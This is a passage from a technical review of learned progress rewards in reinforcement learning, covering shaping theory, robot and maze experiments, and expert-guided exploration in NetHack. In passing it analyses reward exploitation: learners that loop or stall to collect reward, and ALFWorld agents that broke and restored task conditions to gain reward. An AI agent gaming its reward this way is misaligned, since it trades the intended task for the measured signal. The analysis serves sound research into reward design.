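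A progress reward can therefore teach a lasting preference only by departing from exact shaping, and the part that departs serves as the goal. Suppose the estimator scores a ball pressed against the outside of the basket too highly. If the estimate is used as a shaping potential alongside a true task reward, this error wastes some practice, but if the estimate is the only reward, pressing the ball against the basket becomes part of the learner's task.

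Some methods have a task reward that looks separate but comes from the same estimator. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds exact shaping to a reward of 1 for completing the task. To let a robot practise without constant supervision, it counts the task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so a failed state that the estimator scores at 0.96 counts as a success. The theorem still applies, but it preserves the best policy for reaching a score of 0.95, whether or not the task is done. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) likewise ends an attempt when its model predicts that very few steps remain.

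### What the change in the estimate rewards

The reward f(s′) − f(s) also looks as if it should telescope to almost nothing. It does when γ = 1, leaving f(s_T) − f(s₀), so that only the final estimate matters. With a discount, the terms no longer cancel completely. An intermediate state s_t adds γ^(t−1)f(s_t) when the learner arrives and subtracts γ^t f(s_t) when it leaves. Collecting these terms gives an identity that Tan and colleagues derive:

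$$G = -f(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}f(s_t) + \gamma^{T-1}f(s_T).$$

The weights on the states after the first add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of their estimates, minus the estimate at the start. Tan and colleagues do not describe the return this way, but it implies that no behaviour can earn more than jumping straight to the state with the highest estimate and staying or finishing there. The estimator's highest output is therefore effectively the goal. The weight on the final state also depends strongly on the length of the attempt. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.91 for an attempt of 10 steps but only 0.007 for one of 500 steps, where nearly all the weight is on the states in between.

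This can make a learner prefer a slower route. Suppose the demonstrator always carries the ball to the basket in 20 steps, and the estimate rises steadily from 0 to 1. Carrying the ball then earns 0.910. Suppose the learner discovers that it can throw the ball in within 12 steps. If the estimator has never seen a throw and outputs 0 until the ball lands, throwing earns 0.895. A success-only reward would favour the throw, 0.895 to 0.826. (This example and the numerical ones that follow are illustrations worked out from the formulas, not experimental results.)

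*Grana* (2026) uses the change in the estimate to train robot policies from recorded data. It sums the discounted changes over short runs of actions. If the discounting is consistent from one run to the next, these sums add up to the same total, so the identity still applies.

### Waiting next to the goal

Tan and colleagues conclude from their identity that rewarding the change in estimated progress encourages a learner to reach a high-progress state and stagnate. They assume that the attempt runs forever, which removes the identity's final term. If attempts end on success, that term can determine whether the reward encourages stagnation.

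Suppose the arm holds the ball over the basket, one step from the goal, with an estimate of 0.95. Opening the fingers is certain to work, raises the estimate to 1 and ends the attempt. With γ = 0.99, the totals are:

| Reward at each step | Wait forever | Finish now |
|---|---|---|
| f(s′) | 95 | 1 |
| f(s′) − f(s) | 0 | 0.05 |
| γf(s′) − f(s), with a final potential of 0 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

If the estimate itself is the reward, a learner that waits where the estimate is 0.95 receives 0.95 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.95/(1 − 0.99) = 95. Finishing gives a reward of 1 and no later rewards. Waiting is better only because finishing ends the attempt. If the learner could stay at the goal and collect 1 at every step, finishing would be worth 100. Under exact shaping, the reward is −0.0095 for each step of waiting and −0.95 for finishing, so the discounted totals are equal.

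The change in the estimate favours finishing, and a decomposition by Ghasemipour and colleagues helps to explain why:

$$f(s')-f(s) = (1-\gamma)f(s') + \bigl[\gamma f(s')-f(s)\bigr].$$

The first part is the estimate scaled down by a factor of 100. Alone, it would give 0.95 for waiting and 0.01 for finishing. The part in brackets is shaping, except that the final state keeps its estimate of 1 instead of getting a potential of zero. This adds 0.99 for a learner that finishes, so finishing gives 1.00 and waiting gives 0.95, before subtracting the starting estimate from both. The learner gets a similar bonus, γ times the final estimate, however the attempt ends, even if it runs out of time.

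Stagnation is a real danger when the last step is risky. Suppose that opening the fingers works with probability p, and that otherwise the ball rolls out of reach and the estimate drops to 0 for good. The expected reward for trying is

$$0.05\,p - 0.95\,(1-p) = p - 0.95.$$

Waiting earns 0, so trying is worthwhile only if it works more than 95 per cent of the time. A learner that gets the ball into the basket on half of its tries would therefore do better under the progress reward to keep holding it, whereas under a success-only reward any chance of success would be better than waiting. The threshold is lower if the arm can retrieve the ball and try again. Tan and colleagues describe this kind of behaviour on real robots. Without exact shaping, policies stopped in "good-enough" states and average success fell from 85 to 41 per cent.

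### Rewards that pay for going in circles

When a reward is the change in a single function, the gains and losses around a loop cancel, apart from the effect of discounting. The weighted average also limits how much reward a learner can get by looping forever. Rewards computed from pairs of frames do not always have these protections, and rewards that count only gains have neither.

If an estimator compares two frames, its outputs may not add up to zero over a sequence that ends where it began. In recording C of the ball-and-basket example, the label was +2 for picking up the ball and +3 for dropping it. An estimator that reproduced both labels would credit the arm with five steps of progress each time it picked up the ball and dropped it, even though the scene ended up the same as before.

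Predicted gains and losses in progress can also fail to cancel because of how they are defined. Tan and colleagues train their model to express an advance as a share of the distance still to go, and a setback as a share of the distance already covered. Going from progress 0.50 to 0.75 is then +0.50, because it covers half of what remains, but going back is only −0.33. Using these numbers directly as the reward would give the learner 0.17 per round trip. Tan and colleagues avoid this by converting them into a running estimate of total progress and basing the reward on that. Part of the running estimate depends on earlier predictions, so the same scene can get different values on different visits. Exact shaping still telescopes if the value subtracted when the learner leaves a state is the same one added when it arrived.

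Jenner and colleagues proved that if a pairwise reward gives the same total to all endless paths from the same start, it must have the exact shaping form for some bounded potential. Any pairwise reward without this form therefore favours some endless paths over others, and the favoured paths are not guaranteed to be useful.

Rewarding increases in the progress estimate without penalizing decreases is worse. If picking up the ball earns 0.15 and dropping it is not penalized, a learner that alternates between them forever collects 0.15/(1 − 0.99²), or about 7.5, with a discount factor of 0.99. Finishing the task from the same starting point, where the estimate is 0.20, earns at most 0.80.

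Limiting the size of each reward can also let an agent gain reward by losing progress and then regaining it. If the limit is 0.3 per step, an agent whose progress falls by 0.6 in one step loses only 0.3, but it gains 0.6 by recovering in two equal steps. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often AI agents did something similar when trained with this limit on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They broke and then restored a condition of the task in 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of 57,600 attempts. On average, the limit removed slightly more reward than it added. So the agents had not learned to exploit the loophole on any scale, although they might on other tasks or with longer training.

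### Goal proximity as the demonstrator's value function

Goal proximity has another interpretation, which helps to predict what a learner will pick up from a slow or careless demonstrator. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect from there. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by δ for each step on the way. A demonstrator who needs K more steps then collects δ^K, which is exactly the goal-proximity label. An estimator trained with squared error learns the average label for each state, so with enough data

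$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{K} \mid s\right] = V^{\text{demonstrator}}(s).$$

*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) proves a general version in which the value of an action equals the discounted probability of reaching the goal under a fixed policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues give a version without discounting, in which each step before the goal has a reward of −1 and the expected number of steps remaining is the negative of the demonstrator's value. The elapsed fraction can't be interpreted as a value in this way because it also depends on how much time the demonstrator has already used.

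Lee and colleagues add a loss term on the learner's own states, which lowers this estimate. If the learner eventually visits the same states as often as the demonstrator, the output that minimizes the loss is half the demonstrator's value. Lee and colleagues also write that slow and fast demonstrations give the same progress, but this is not true of goal proximity.

A demonstrator's value function reflects the demonstrator's skill as well as the difficulty of the task. Suppose an expert always carries the ball around the left of an obstacle in 20 steps, while a beginner always carries it around the right in 30. A well-trained arm could take the right-hand route in 10. With δ = 0.95, the estimate is 0.36 at the start of the left-hand route and 0.21 at the start of the right-hand route, so the reward favours the route that is longer for the learner.

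A learner that looks only one step ahead could still improve on the demonstrator. Suppose the reward is exact shaping with discount factor γ = δ. Each step of a demonstration before the last then earns δ·δ^(K−1) − δ^K = 0. A step that brings the goal closer than the demonstrator's usual step earns more than zero, and a worse step earns less. Over a whole attempt, these rewards cancel out because the potential drops to zero at the end.

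Ghasemipour and colleagues make a similar point about the change in steps to go. With γ near 0, training resembles one step of improvement on the demonstrator, while with γ near 1 it favours paths through states where the demonstrator does well. They tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a target, using demonstrations that visited five waypoints first. Cloning reproduced the detours, but practising with the progress reward quickly brought the policy close to the optimal route without access to the true reward.

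Leaving out failed attempts causes a different error. An estimator trained only on successes learns how long success takes, but not how likely it is. Suppose the demonstrator reaches the goal from one state in 10 steps but only half the time, and from another in 20 steps every time. With δ = 0.95, the true values are 0.30 and 0.36, but the estimator outputs 0.60 and 0.36, so it ranks the riskier state higher.

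Schroecker and Isbell show the same bias in a different method, which relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching whatever they reached. In their example, a learner has to walk around a cliff while random disturbances push it sideways. It learns about the real goal only from attempts that got there, so it underestimates the risk of falling and chooses a shorter but too dangerous path.

### Tasks without steady progress

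Some tasks, such as running and balancing, have no finish for a demonstrator to approach. For these tasks, the problems start with the progress labels. The following argument is an inference from how the labels work, not a published result.

Suppose a recording contains 20 identical running strides, and the state describes the runner's pose but not its position on the track. Each pose occurs 20 times, at elapsed fractions of the recording spread from near 0 to near 1. Averaging these fractions gives an estimate of 0.475 for the pose at the start of a stride and 0.525 for the pose at the end. The estimate rises by 0.05 during each stride and falls back when the next one begins. If the reward is the change in this estimate, the learner gets almost nothing for a complete stride. It would get the most reward by freezing in the pose that the recorded strides happen to end in.

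Adding the distance covered to the state would make progress measurable again. But the task would then be to reach a certain place, and the estimator would have to extrapolate beyond the longest distance in the recordings.

In cart-pole, a standard balancing task, a cart moves from side to side to keep a hinged pole upright. The first and last frames of a perfect demonstration look much the same, so the average elapsed fraction is about 0.5 for any upright pole. If the reward is the change in this estimate, it is roughly zero while the pole stays up. A falling pole is an unfamiliar state, so the estimate could rise or fall.

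Rewarding the estimate itself works better in cart-pole, because the learner receives about 0.5 for every step until the pole falls. This resembles the usual task reward, which Suay and colleagues give as 1 for each such step. Rewarding the estimate encourages the learner to prolong an attempt, which is a drawback one step from a goal but useful when the task is to keep going. Lee and colleagues credit this bias with helping the learner survive longer on two of their tasks.

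Potentials can still speed up learning on balancing and running tasks, but they have to come from something other than time order. For pole balancing, Suay and colleagues suggest the negative of the pole's angle from the vertical. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* applies potentials to a simulated humanoid learning to run, alongside simple task rewards that express the intended behaviour. In both cases, someone has already specified what the learner should do.

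## Controlled experiments on simulated navigation and manipulation

Lee and colleagues tested whether an imperfect progress estimator can guide a learner all the way through a task, which the theory of what a progress reward favours does not settle. They used six simulated tasks: two in mazes, one with a four-legged walker, two with a robot arm and one with a robot hand.

In all six tasks the state included the goal, such as a marked square on a map or a block's target angle, so the experiments do not test whether a learner can infer an unknown goal. The demonstrations also covered many goals, which let the estimator learn how progress depends on the goal.

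### Training the estimator and the learner together

The method has five steps:

1. Train five networks on the demonstrations to predict goal proximity, δ^(T−t), with δ = 0.95. Their average output is the estimate f(s). The standard deviation of their outputs, U(s), measures how much they disagree.
2. Let the current policy practise, and record the states it visits.
3. Reward each step with the increase in the estimate, minus a penalty for disagreement:

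$$r_t = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t) - \lambda\, U(s_{t+1}).$$

4. Improve the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Train the five networks again, using the same labels for the demonstrations and a label of zero for every state from the learner's practice. Then return to step 2.

The penalty discourages the learner from entering unfamiliar states, where the networks are more likely to disagree.

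The zero labels make the method closely resemble adversarial imitation, in which a classifier's label is 1 for every demonstrated state. The method differs in that the progress estimator's label is 1 only for the final demonstrated state and is 0.36 for a state 20 steps from the goal.

The estimator is trained without information about which of the learner's attempts succeeded, so successful attempts are labeled zero too. In one successful attempt at picking up a block, the estimate rose only from 0.015 to 0.072. The group rescaled rewards during training, so even small increases could guide the policy.

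### Practising where the demonstrator had not been

Lee and colleagues tested whether progress estimates generalize to situations missing from the demonstrations. In the mazes, they left some starting positions and goals out of the demonstrations, but the learner encountered all of them. In the other tasks, the learner faced more random variation than the demonstrator had. They trained each method five times per task, for 5 million steps.

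The experiments compared the progress method with behavioral cloning and GAIL, the original adversarial imitation method, both of which received the demonstrator's actions. They also included other methods that, like the progress method, learned without actions.

| Task | How practice differed from the demonstrations | Success with progress reward | Success with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through four rooms to a goal | Demonstrations covered 25% of starts and goals | Almost 100% | Cloning about 60%, GAIL about 30% |
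| Walk to a flag on four legs | Random noise in the starting pose | 35% | Methods without actions 1–7% |
| Pick up a block and carry it to a target | Block and target spread over a region 1.75 times as large | About 80% | Cloning about 40% |
| Push a block to a target | Same as above | Over 90% | All lower |

On the four-legged walker, cloning and GAIL did better than the progress reward.

The four-room task gives the clearest evidence on generalisation because it was tested with demonstrations covering 100, 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the starts and goals. The progress learner reached almost 100 per cent success within 2 million steps at every level of coverage. The other methods that learn without action data struggled whenever coverage was incomplete. A map of the progress learner's estimates showed that they followed the route through the rooms rather than the straight-line distance to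 the goal.

In the second maze, which has continuous movement, the progress reward did better than cloning and the adversarial methods, but the method that Ding and colleagues proposed in 2019 did best at every level of coverage. That method receives a reward for reaching the goal, and it learns from failed attempts by treating the places they reached as goals. A success-only reward can therefore work better than a progress estimate if a program can check for success and the learner sometimes succeeds by chance.

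### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out what produced these results, Lee and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method on four of the tasks. Their baseline was an adversarial method whose classifier takes one state at a time as input. The gains below are averages over these tasks. The paper gives them as percentages, but they fit its other results best as percentage points.

| Method | Gain over the baseline |
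|---|---|
| Classifier with uncertainty penalty | 18.4 |
| Classifier made of several networks | 19.6 |
| Progress estimator, rewarding the estimate | 25.8 |
| The same, with uncertainty penalty | 26.4 |
| Progress estimator, rewarding the change in the estimate | 66.7 |
| The same, with uncertainty penalty | 68.7 |

Progress labels may explain less of the improvement than the last two rows suggest, because the same labels gave 26 points with one form of reward and 67 with the other. The comparison did not include a reward based on the change in a classifier's output, so it cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the reward's form.

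On average, the uncertainty penalty added 18.4 points to the classifier and 2 points or less to the progress estimator. This suggests that the penalty and the progress estimator do not reinforce each other, contrary to Lee and colleagues' description. The penalty was more useful for picking up the block, where λ = 0.001 worked best. A larger penalty kept the learner from exploring, and a smaller one let it exploit uncertain estimates.

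Step 5 made a much larger difference. When the group trained the estimator on the demonstrations and then left it unchanged, the learner failed to pick up the block, and results were similar on the other tasks. Skipping the initial training on demonstrations only slowed learning. So time order alone was not enough in these experiments. The estimator also needed continual correction on the states the learner reached, which is the part the method shares with adversarial imitation.

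To test whether overfitting caused the classifier's poor results, the group used spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change. This raised the classifier's success rate on the block-lifting task from 1.4 to 14.6 per cent, still far below the progress method's 75.5 per cent.

The choice of label mattered less, except that ranking worked badly. Labels that rose linearly with time worked about as well as goal proximity or slightly worse, and values of δ near 0.95 gave similar results. In the ranking version, one network learned both to order the demonstration's states and to rank them above the learner's states. Yang and colleagues' later ranking method uses a separate classifier for the second task.

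### A task that favours a biased reward

The robot hand had to turn a block to a target angle. Because this was hard, the group narrowed the range of angles and provided 10,000 demonstrations. Even so, the change in estimated progress worked poorly as a reward, and subtracting 0.005 at every step did not fix the problem, while the adversarial baseline did well.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the adversarial reward, log c − log(1 − c), which is negative whenever the classifier's output c is below 0.5. On the learner's states c is usually below 0.5, so the learner receives a negative reward at almost every step. Attempts at this task could end early only on success, so the learner could cut these losses short only by succeeding. When the group replaced c with the progress estimate in the same formula, the learner did better than both the adversarial baseline and GAIL.

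This is weak evidence that the estimator measured progress. In four frames from a successful attempt, the estimate went from 0.464 to 0.013, 0.004 and 0.006, because the learner turned the block in a way that did not appear in the demonstrations. An estimate of 0.006 gives a reward of about −5.1 per step, so the learner was penalized more per step late in the attempt than at the start. It still learned the task because finishing ended the penalties. The group adds that the estimates near the goal were at least higher than the classifiers', which may explain the better result.

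The task's rules also provided some information about the goal. The simulator checked the block's angle and ended the attempt on success, so the success test affected the learner's behaviour even though it was not part of any reward.

### Learners that can outdo the demonstrator

A robot can often move in ways that its demonstrator cannot. A person with a joystick may be able to move an arm along only one axis at a time, whereas the arm can move along all of them at once. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* argues that zero labels are harmful in such cases, because the learner loses reward as soon as it enters a shortcut that the demonstrator never took.

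The paper's remedy, called GRIP, looks for better labels than zero. It passes each of the learner's states through the network several times, switching off different random parts of the network each time. If the outputs vary no more than they do on the most uncertain demonstrated state, GRIP treats the estimate as reliable. It then finds stretches of the learner's attempt that start and end in reliable states and fills in the labels between them. Suppose a stretch has m steps, and the estimates at its two ends correspond to k₀ and k₁ steps to go. The state after j steps gets the label

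$$\delta^{\,k_0 + \frac{j}{m}(k_1 - k_0)}.$$

For example, the learner might leave the demonstrated route 30 steps from the goal and rejoin it 8 steps later, at a point 10 steps from the goal. With δ = 0.95, the labels rise from 0.21 to 0.60 along the shortcut. The state halfway along gets 0.36 instead of 0, so the estimator learns that the shortcut makes progress toward the goal.

Labels from a poorly trained estimator can mislead the learner, so GRIP at first replaces all of them with zero, then does so less often as training continues. Without this precaution, the learner failed at picking up a block. States outside the reliable stretches are always labeled zero.

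The researchers measured the average length of an attempt, counting each failure as the maximum length. In a grid maze, the demonstrator could move in four directions and needed 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally, which made a 24-step route possible. GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, and every other method averaged more than 32, including Lee and colleagues' original method. But GRIP's advantage depended on the settings. With ten rounds of initial training on the demonstration instead of two, it averaged 33.5 steps, more than the demonstrator needed.

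Results from a continuous maze give less support to the objection. The demonstrator could use only a tenth of the maximum acceleration and took 264 steps on average, compared with about 100 for GRIP and 113 for the original method. The original method more than halved the demonstrator's time despite its zero labels, perhaps because a learner can speed up without leaving the demonstrated route. Adding a penalty for each step to the original method did not close the remaining gap, as it still averaged between 111 and 119 steps with three different penalties.

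The objection is stronger in a task where a WidowX robot arm picks up a cube. People demonstrated the task in simulation, using a controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. Only cloning and GRIP learned the task in simulation, while the original method failed. On the physical arm, the cloned policy took 100 seconds and GRIP's policy took 12. The paper describes GRIP as ten times faster, although the ratio is closer to eight.

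GRIP may lose some protection against mistaken estimates by allowing shortcuts. Zero labels lower high estimates, including mistaken ones, in states that the learner keeps visiting. If the networks were confident but wrong about a ball pressed against the outside of the basket, GRIP could treat that state as reliable and label the steps towards it as progress. This risk follows from how the method works, not from a reported failure.

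### Learning from video with a success signal

*TimeRewarder* uses camera images and ten Meta-World tasks, including the ball-and-basket task. Its estimator predicts the signed temporal distance between two frames, and the reward at each step of practice is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the current one. The estimator trains on 100 videos per task, recorded by scripted programs, and then stays fixed.

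Within 200,000 steps of practice, the learner succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks. It also did better on nine tasks than a learner trained with Meta-World's hand-written dense reward, and better than learners trained with several other progress rewards. The results are averages over eight training runs.

In these runs, however, the learner also received a bonus whenever the simulator reported success. The bonus was ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 attempts. Without it, the learner never completed a task within 200,000 steps, though it learned to do parts of them. The main result is therefore evidence that progress can guide a learner towards a goal someone has already defined, but not that it can replace the definition. With longer practice, the learner might have completed tasks without the bonus, since Lee and colleagues allowed 25 times as many steps.

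A further experiment, on pushing a cube in another simulator, doesn't settle the matter because *TimeRewarder* describes the training inconsistently. It describes the training as using only the learned rewards, but also as having the same set-up as the Meta-World runs, which included the bonus.

The success bonus may be one reason why a fixed estimator was good enough here but failed for Lee and colleagues. Another may be that the estimator also trained on pairs of frames in reverse order, with negative labels. When the researchers left these pairs out, success dropped sharply on the basketball task and on a task of pushing a kettle with a stick. Without them, the estimator credited failed grasps as partial successes.

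Predicting a single number instead of choosing among 20 distance bins hurt performance on basketball and on taking a ring off a peg. In both tasks, a short decisive movement follows a long preparation, and the single-number version smoothed over that movement. Judging each frame separately instead of comparing two frames also gave worse results.

Three progress estimators scored a failed basketball attempt differently when the gripper closed on the ball but never lifted it. *TimeRewarder* gave the grasp partial credit. VIP, which is based on distance to a goal image, gave it none. PROGRESSOR, which estimates where a frame lies between a starting image and a goal image, gave close to its maximum score as soon as the gripper had the ball. The researchers picked this attempt as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often each estimator makes such errors.

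VIP's loss has no minimum, according to a proof in *TimeRewarder*, and this may also have affected the comparison. For a recording with N steps, multiplying all the correct distances by a constant c makes the loss equal to 1 − cγ^N, which keeps falling as c grows. The distances can therefore stay in proportion while their overall size drifts. In practice, training often appeared to settle anyway.

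The researchers also tested whether videos of people could make up for a lack of robot demonstrations. For three of the tasks, they combined one Meta-World recording with 20 real-world videos of a person doing the same task. Success rates were low with either source alone and substantially higher with both.

### Staying close to a single demonstration

A learner can also get useful rewards from a demonstration without estimating progress. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, reward the learner for reaching states from which one action could take it to a demonstrated state. "Proximity" means closeness to the demonstrator's path, regardless of how far along it the learner is.

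To measure this, they train a classifier D(s, s′) to judge whether one action can lead from s to s′. The learner's own moves serve as positive examples. Random pairs of states and the learner's moves in reverse serve as negative ones. With demonstrated states e₀, …, e_N, the reward for arriving in state s is

$$r(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} D(s, e_i).$$

This sum does not depend on the order of the demonstrated states, so a learner one action away from the start of the demonstration gets as much credit as one that is one action away from the end.

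In a small grid maze, the group compared this one-action reward with one based on straight-line distance to the demonstration. The learner using straight-line distance got stuck behind a barrier next to the goal. The learner using the one-action reward did not, because it can't move between squares on opposite sides of a barrier in one action.

A reward for staying near the demonstrated path also works for running, where time order provides little information for estimating progress. With one demonstration per task, Chiang and colleagues' method matched the demonstrator on five simulated walking, hopping and running tasks. It also reached 100 per cent success at opening a door with a robot hand, while two of the strongest competing methods stayed below about 40 per cent.

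These results depended on using the demonstrator's actions, either through cloning or through GAIL's reward. Without them, the learner averaged 3,995 on a four-legged walker, compared with the demonstrator's 6,561, though it still matched the demonstrator on a two-legged walker. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the learner must learn what to do once it is back on the path. A likely reason is that the reward leads it to the path but does not indicate which way to go from there.

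The method cannot learn from one demonstration how to handle different goals. Every state in a single recording contains the same goal, so the learner may ignore that part of the state and repeat the recorded movements even when the goal changes. Chiang and colleagues therefore left out the other robot-hand tasks. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using at least 100 demonstrations per task and a variety of goals.

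### What the simulator supplies

A simulator lets researchers change one thing at a time. They can hide three quarters of the starting positions, limit the demonstrator's acceleration or compare a learned route with the shortest one. Such comparisons are much harder on physical robots because wear, lighting and the exact placement of objects also vary.

Lee and colleagues generated the simulated demonstrations with a shortest-path search, a maze planner, scripted arm movements and trained policies. Such demonstrators rarely hesitate or fumble, however, so the experiments provide little evidence of how pauses and mistakes in human recordings would affect the estimator. The group also used a hand-written reward to produce the walker's demonstrations, training a policy for 40 million steps with a reward based on its distance from the goal.

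Simulated practice is also fast. Each attempt at picking up the block lasted at most 50 steps, so 5 million steps amount to at least 100,000 attempts. Training took around three hours, with 32 copies of the simulation running in parallel. If a single physical arm needed ten seconds per attempt, including putting the block back, the same practice would take about 12 days without a break.

Access to the true reward also helps in deciding when to stop training. Chiang and colleagues took their main results from the version of each policy that scored best on the true reward, which is impossible without that reward. Their learned reward was a poor guide because it sometimes fell while the policy improved. As the classifier became more accurate, it assigned lower rewards to everything. They corrected for this by dividing the learner's total learned reward by the demonstration's. The versions they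 chose with this ratio scored only 2 to 4 per cent below the best ones on average.

Camera images are harder to transfer from a simulator to a real room. For the WidowX arm, *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* therefore gave the policy the cube's position and whether the gripper was holding it, instead of images. It also placed the cube at only three fixed positions.

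## Progress learned from expert play in NetHack

A learner could finish the simulated maze and robot tasks within a few hundred steps, but a full game of NetHack can take an experienced player more than 24 hours and 30,000 actions. NetHack is a dungeon game for text terminals in which the player descends through more than 50 levels, finds the Amulet of Yendor and carries it back to the surface. Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) used NetHack in *Learning About Progress from Experts* to test whether recordings of experts could guide a learner when the game offers little useful reward.

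A beginner never wins NetHack, so a reward for winning gives it nothing to learn from. The in-game score rises during play but is a poor measure of progress, because monsters keep appearing on every level and a learner can raise its score forever by killing weak ones near the entrance. According to *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, human players often try to kill as few monsters as possible, because a low experience level makes dangerous monsters less likely to appear.

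The public server nethack.alt.org had stored 14 years of NetHack play, about 7 million sequences, but only as screen output, without the keys that players pressed. Players also choose their own symbols, colours and screen layouts, and many sessions come from beginners or scripts.

### Rewarding the last eight steps

Bruce and colleagues' method, Explore Like Experts (ELE), first trains a network f to predict the signed logarithm of the temporal distance between two screens from the same game. The screens are up to 10,000 steps apart, and ELE samples them so that gaps of 1 to 10 steps are about as common as gaps of 1,000 to 10,000, as Mazoure, Bruce and colleagues (2023) explain in a follow-up, *Accelerating exploration and representation learning with offline pre-training*.

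The network then stays fixed. At each step of practice, ELE compares the current screen with the one eight steps earlier, converts the output back into a number of steps, and adds it to the task reward r with a weight of 0.01:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = r_t + 0.01\,\hat f(s_{t-8}, s_t), \qquad \hat f = \operatorname{sign}(f)\,\bigl(e^{|f|} - 1\bigr).$$

If the learner takes a staircase to a new level and the network outputs 3, that converts to about 19 steps of expert progress and a bonus of 0.19. The move stays inside the eight-step window for eight steps, so if the output stays the same, the learner receives about 1.5 for it in total.

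ELE adds the progress bonus to a stated goal rather than replacing the goal with it. In most of the experiments, success earned a reward of 1,000. A learner that could play forever at the experts' pace would gain eight steps of progress in every eight, for a bonus of 0.08 per step. With the group's discount factor of 0.997, that is worth about 27 in total. Such a learner would do better to risk dying on any attempt with more than about a 3 per cent chance of earning the 1,000. The threshold was 95 per cent in the earlier example of a ball held over a basket, where progress was the only reward. In ELE, the task reward largely determines what the learner ends up doing, and the bonus helps it find that reward. But until the first success the bonus is all the learner receives, so the experiments test whether estimated progress can lead to a distant goal.

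The group also tried rewarding the estimated distance from the start of the game, which worked poorly. Many different routes can connect two distant situations, so the long-range estimates were noisy. Only about 55 per cent of the network's predictions fell within 50 per cent of the true distance. Rewarding the change in the local estimate from one step to the next worked reasonably well, but not as well as rewarding the local estimate itself.

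A reward based on comparing nearby screens avoids the noise but, like other rewards computed from pairs of frames, could encourage a learner to go in circles. The large task reward limits how much this matters.

### A demonstrator who moves almost at random

Bruce and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 200-by-200 grid. The learner starts in the middle of the left edge, can move in eight directions, and earns a reward of 1,000 for reaching the middle of the right edge. The demonstrator is designed to take the best action only 2.5 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the eight directions at random, so on average it gets one square closer to the goal every 40 steps.

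A progress estimator can still learn the right direction from these demonstrations. Consider the row that contains the goal, where the best action is a step to the right. The demonstrator moves right with a probability of 0.391 and left with a probability of 0.366, counting diagonal moves. Any path that ends d squares to the right has a mirror image that ends d squares to the left. The first path contains d more steps to the right than to the left, so it is (0.391/0.366)^d, or about 1.07^d, times as likely as its mirror image. If a recording contains two positions d squares apart, those are the odds that the demonstrator visited the right-hand one later. (This calculation ignores the edges of the grid and is not in the paper.)

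The odds are barely better than even for neighbouring squares but about 7 to 1 for squares 30 apart. A method that imitates single steps therefore learns from almost pure noise, while one that compares distant moments can pick up a clear trend. Accordingly, the group's map of estimated progress showed positive values to the right of a central square and negative values to the left.

They then trained two learners with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here kept a table of values for the squares. With the task reward alone, the learner was still taking long detours after 20,000 attempts, and its average return had reached about 700. With the progress bonus, the learner soon found nearly the shortest route, and its return rose to almost 1,000, above the demonstrator's average of about 950.

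The example favours the method in one respect, because the demonstrator's mistakes are random and equally likely in every direction, so they average out. If the demonstrator had always walked around the upper edge of the grid, the estimates would have pointed along that detour.

### Why a weak trend helps exploration

To explain the result more generally, Bruce and colleagues treat exploration as a random walk along a line. A walker starts at 0 and earns a reward the first time it crosses a point c within T steps. Its position is

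$$X(t) = W(t) + \mu t,$$

where W is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, and μ is the drift, the average movement per step. Demonstrations reveal the drift of a competent player. Rewarding the learner for following that drift keeps its random exploration close to sensible paths.

Drift can greatly increase the chance of crossing. With the paper's values of c = 200 and T = 2,000, the standard formula for such processes gives a walker without drift about an 8 in a million chance of crossing. A drift of 0.05 raises this to 1.7 per cent, and a drift of 0.1 raises it to 54 per cent.

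The group states that the best drift is c/T, here 0.1. This is correct if the walker has to be near c when time runs out, and their plots of simulated paths show a peak there. If any crossing counts, as in the original set-up, more drift is always better, as their own derivation implies. Similarly, in NetHack, a player who only has to reach a certain level once can rush, but one who has to be alive and well equipped later cannot.

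The argument also assumes that a single direction of progress leads to the reward. It supports the claim that a rough estimate of that direction is useful, but experiments are needed to show whether expert NetHack players reveal such a direction.

### Seven milestones

For their experiments, Bruce and colleagues used 16,478 sessions, with about 184 million transitions, from the ten best players. They ranked players by a score that gives 1 point for the first win with a type of character, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, which favours people who can win with many types. Sessions did not have to end in victory. This is less of a problem for ELE than for methods that label the last frame as success, because ELE's labels depend only on the time between two screens.

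More data did not always help. Recordings from the top 100 players contain three times as many steps as those from the top ten. Larger datasets did well when the task was to raise the score, but the top ten's recordings gave the best results on the hardest task. The top ten's sessions also had the largest share of early play, when all the test tasks take place. The group chose its dataset based on results from two of the tasks it later reported, so those two results may be slightly inflated.

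The players were trying to win the game, not to complete these tasks, and the same estimator served for all seven:

| Task | Task reward | Average episode with ELE, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Each change in the game score | 512 |
| Scout | 1 for each map square revealed | 596 |
| Depth 2 | 1,000 for reaching level 2 | 76 |
| Depth 4 | 1,000 for reaching level 4 | 184 |
| Experience level 2 | 1,000 for reaching it | 133 |
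| Experience level 4 | 1,000 for reaching it | 387 |
| Oracle | 1,000 for standing next to the Oracle | 547 |

The Oracle is a character who lives four to eight levels below the start. An intermediate human player reached her in 48 per cent of 170 games, taking about nine minutes when successful. The learner played a randomly chosen type of character in each game and could use all 121 actions.

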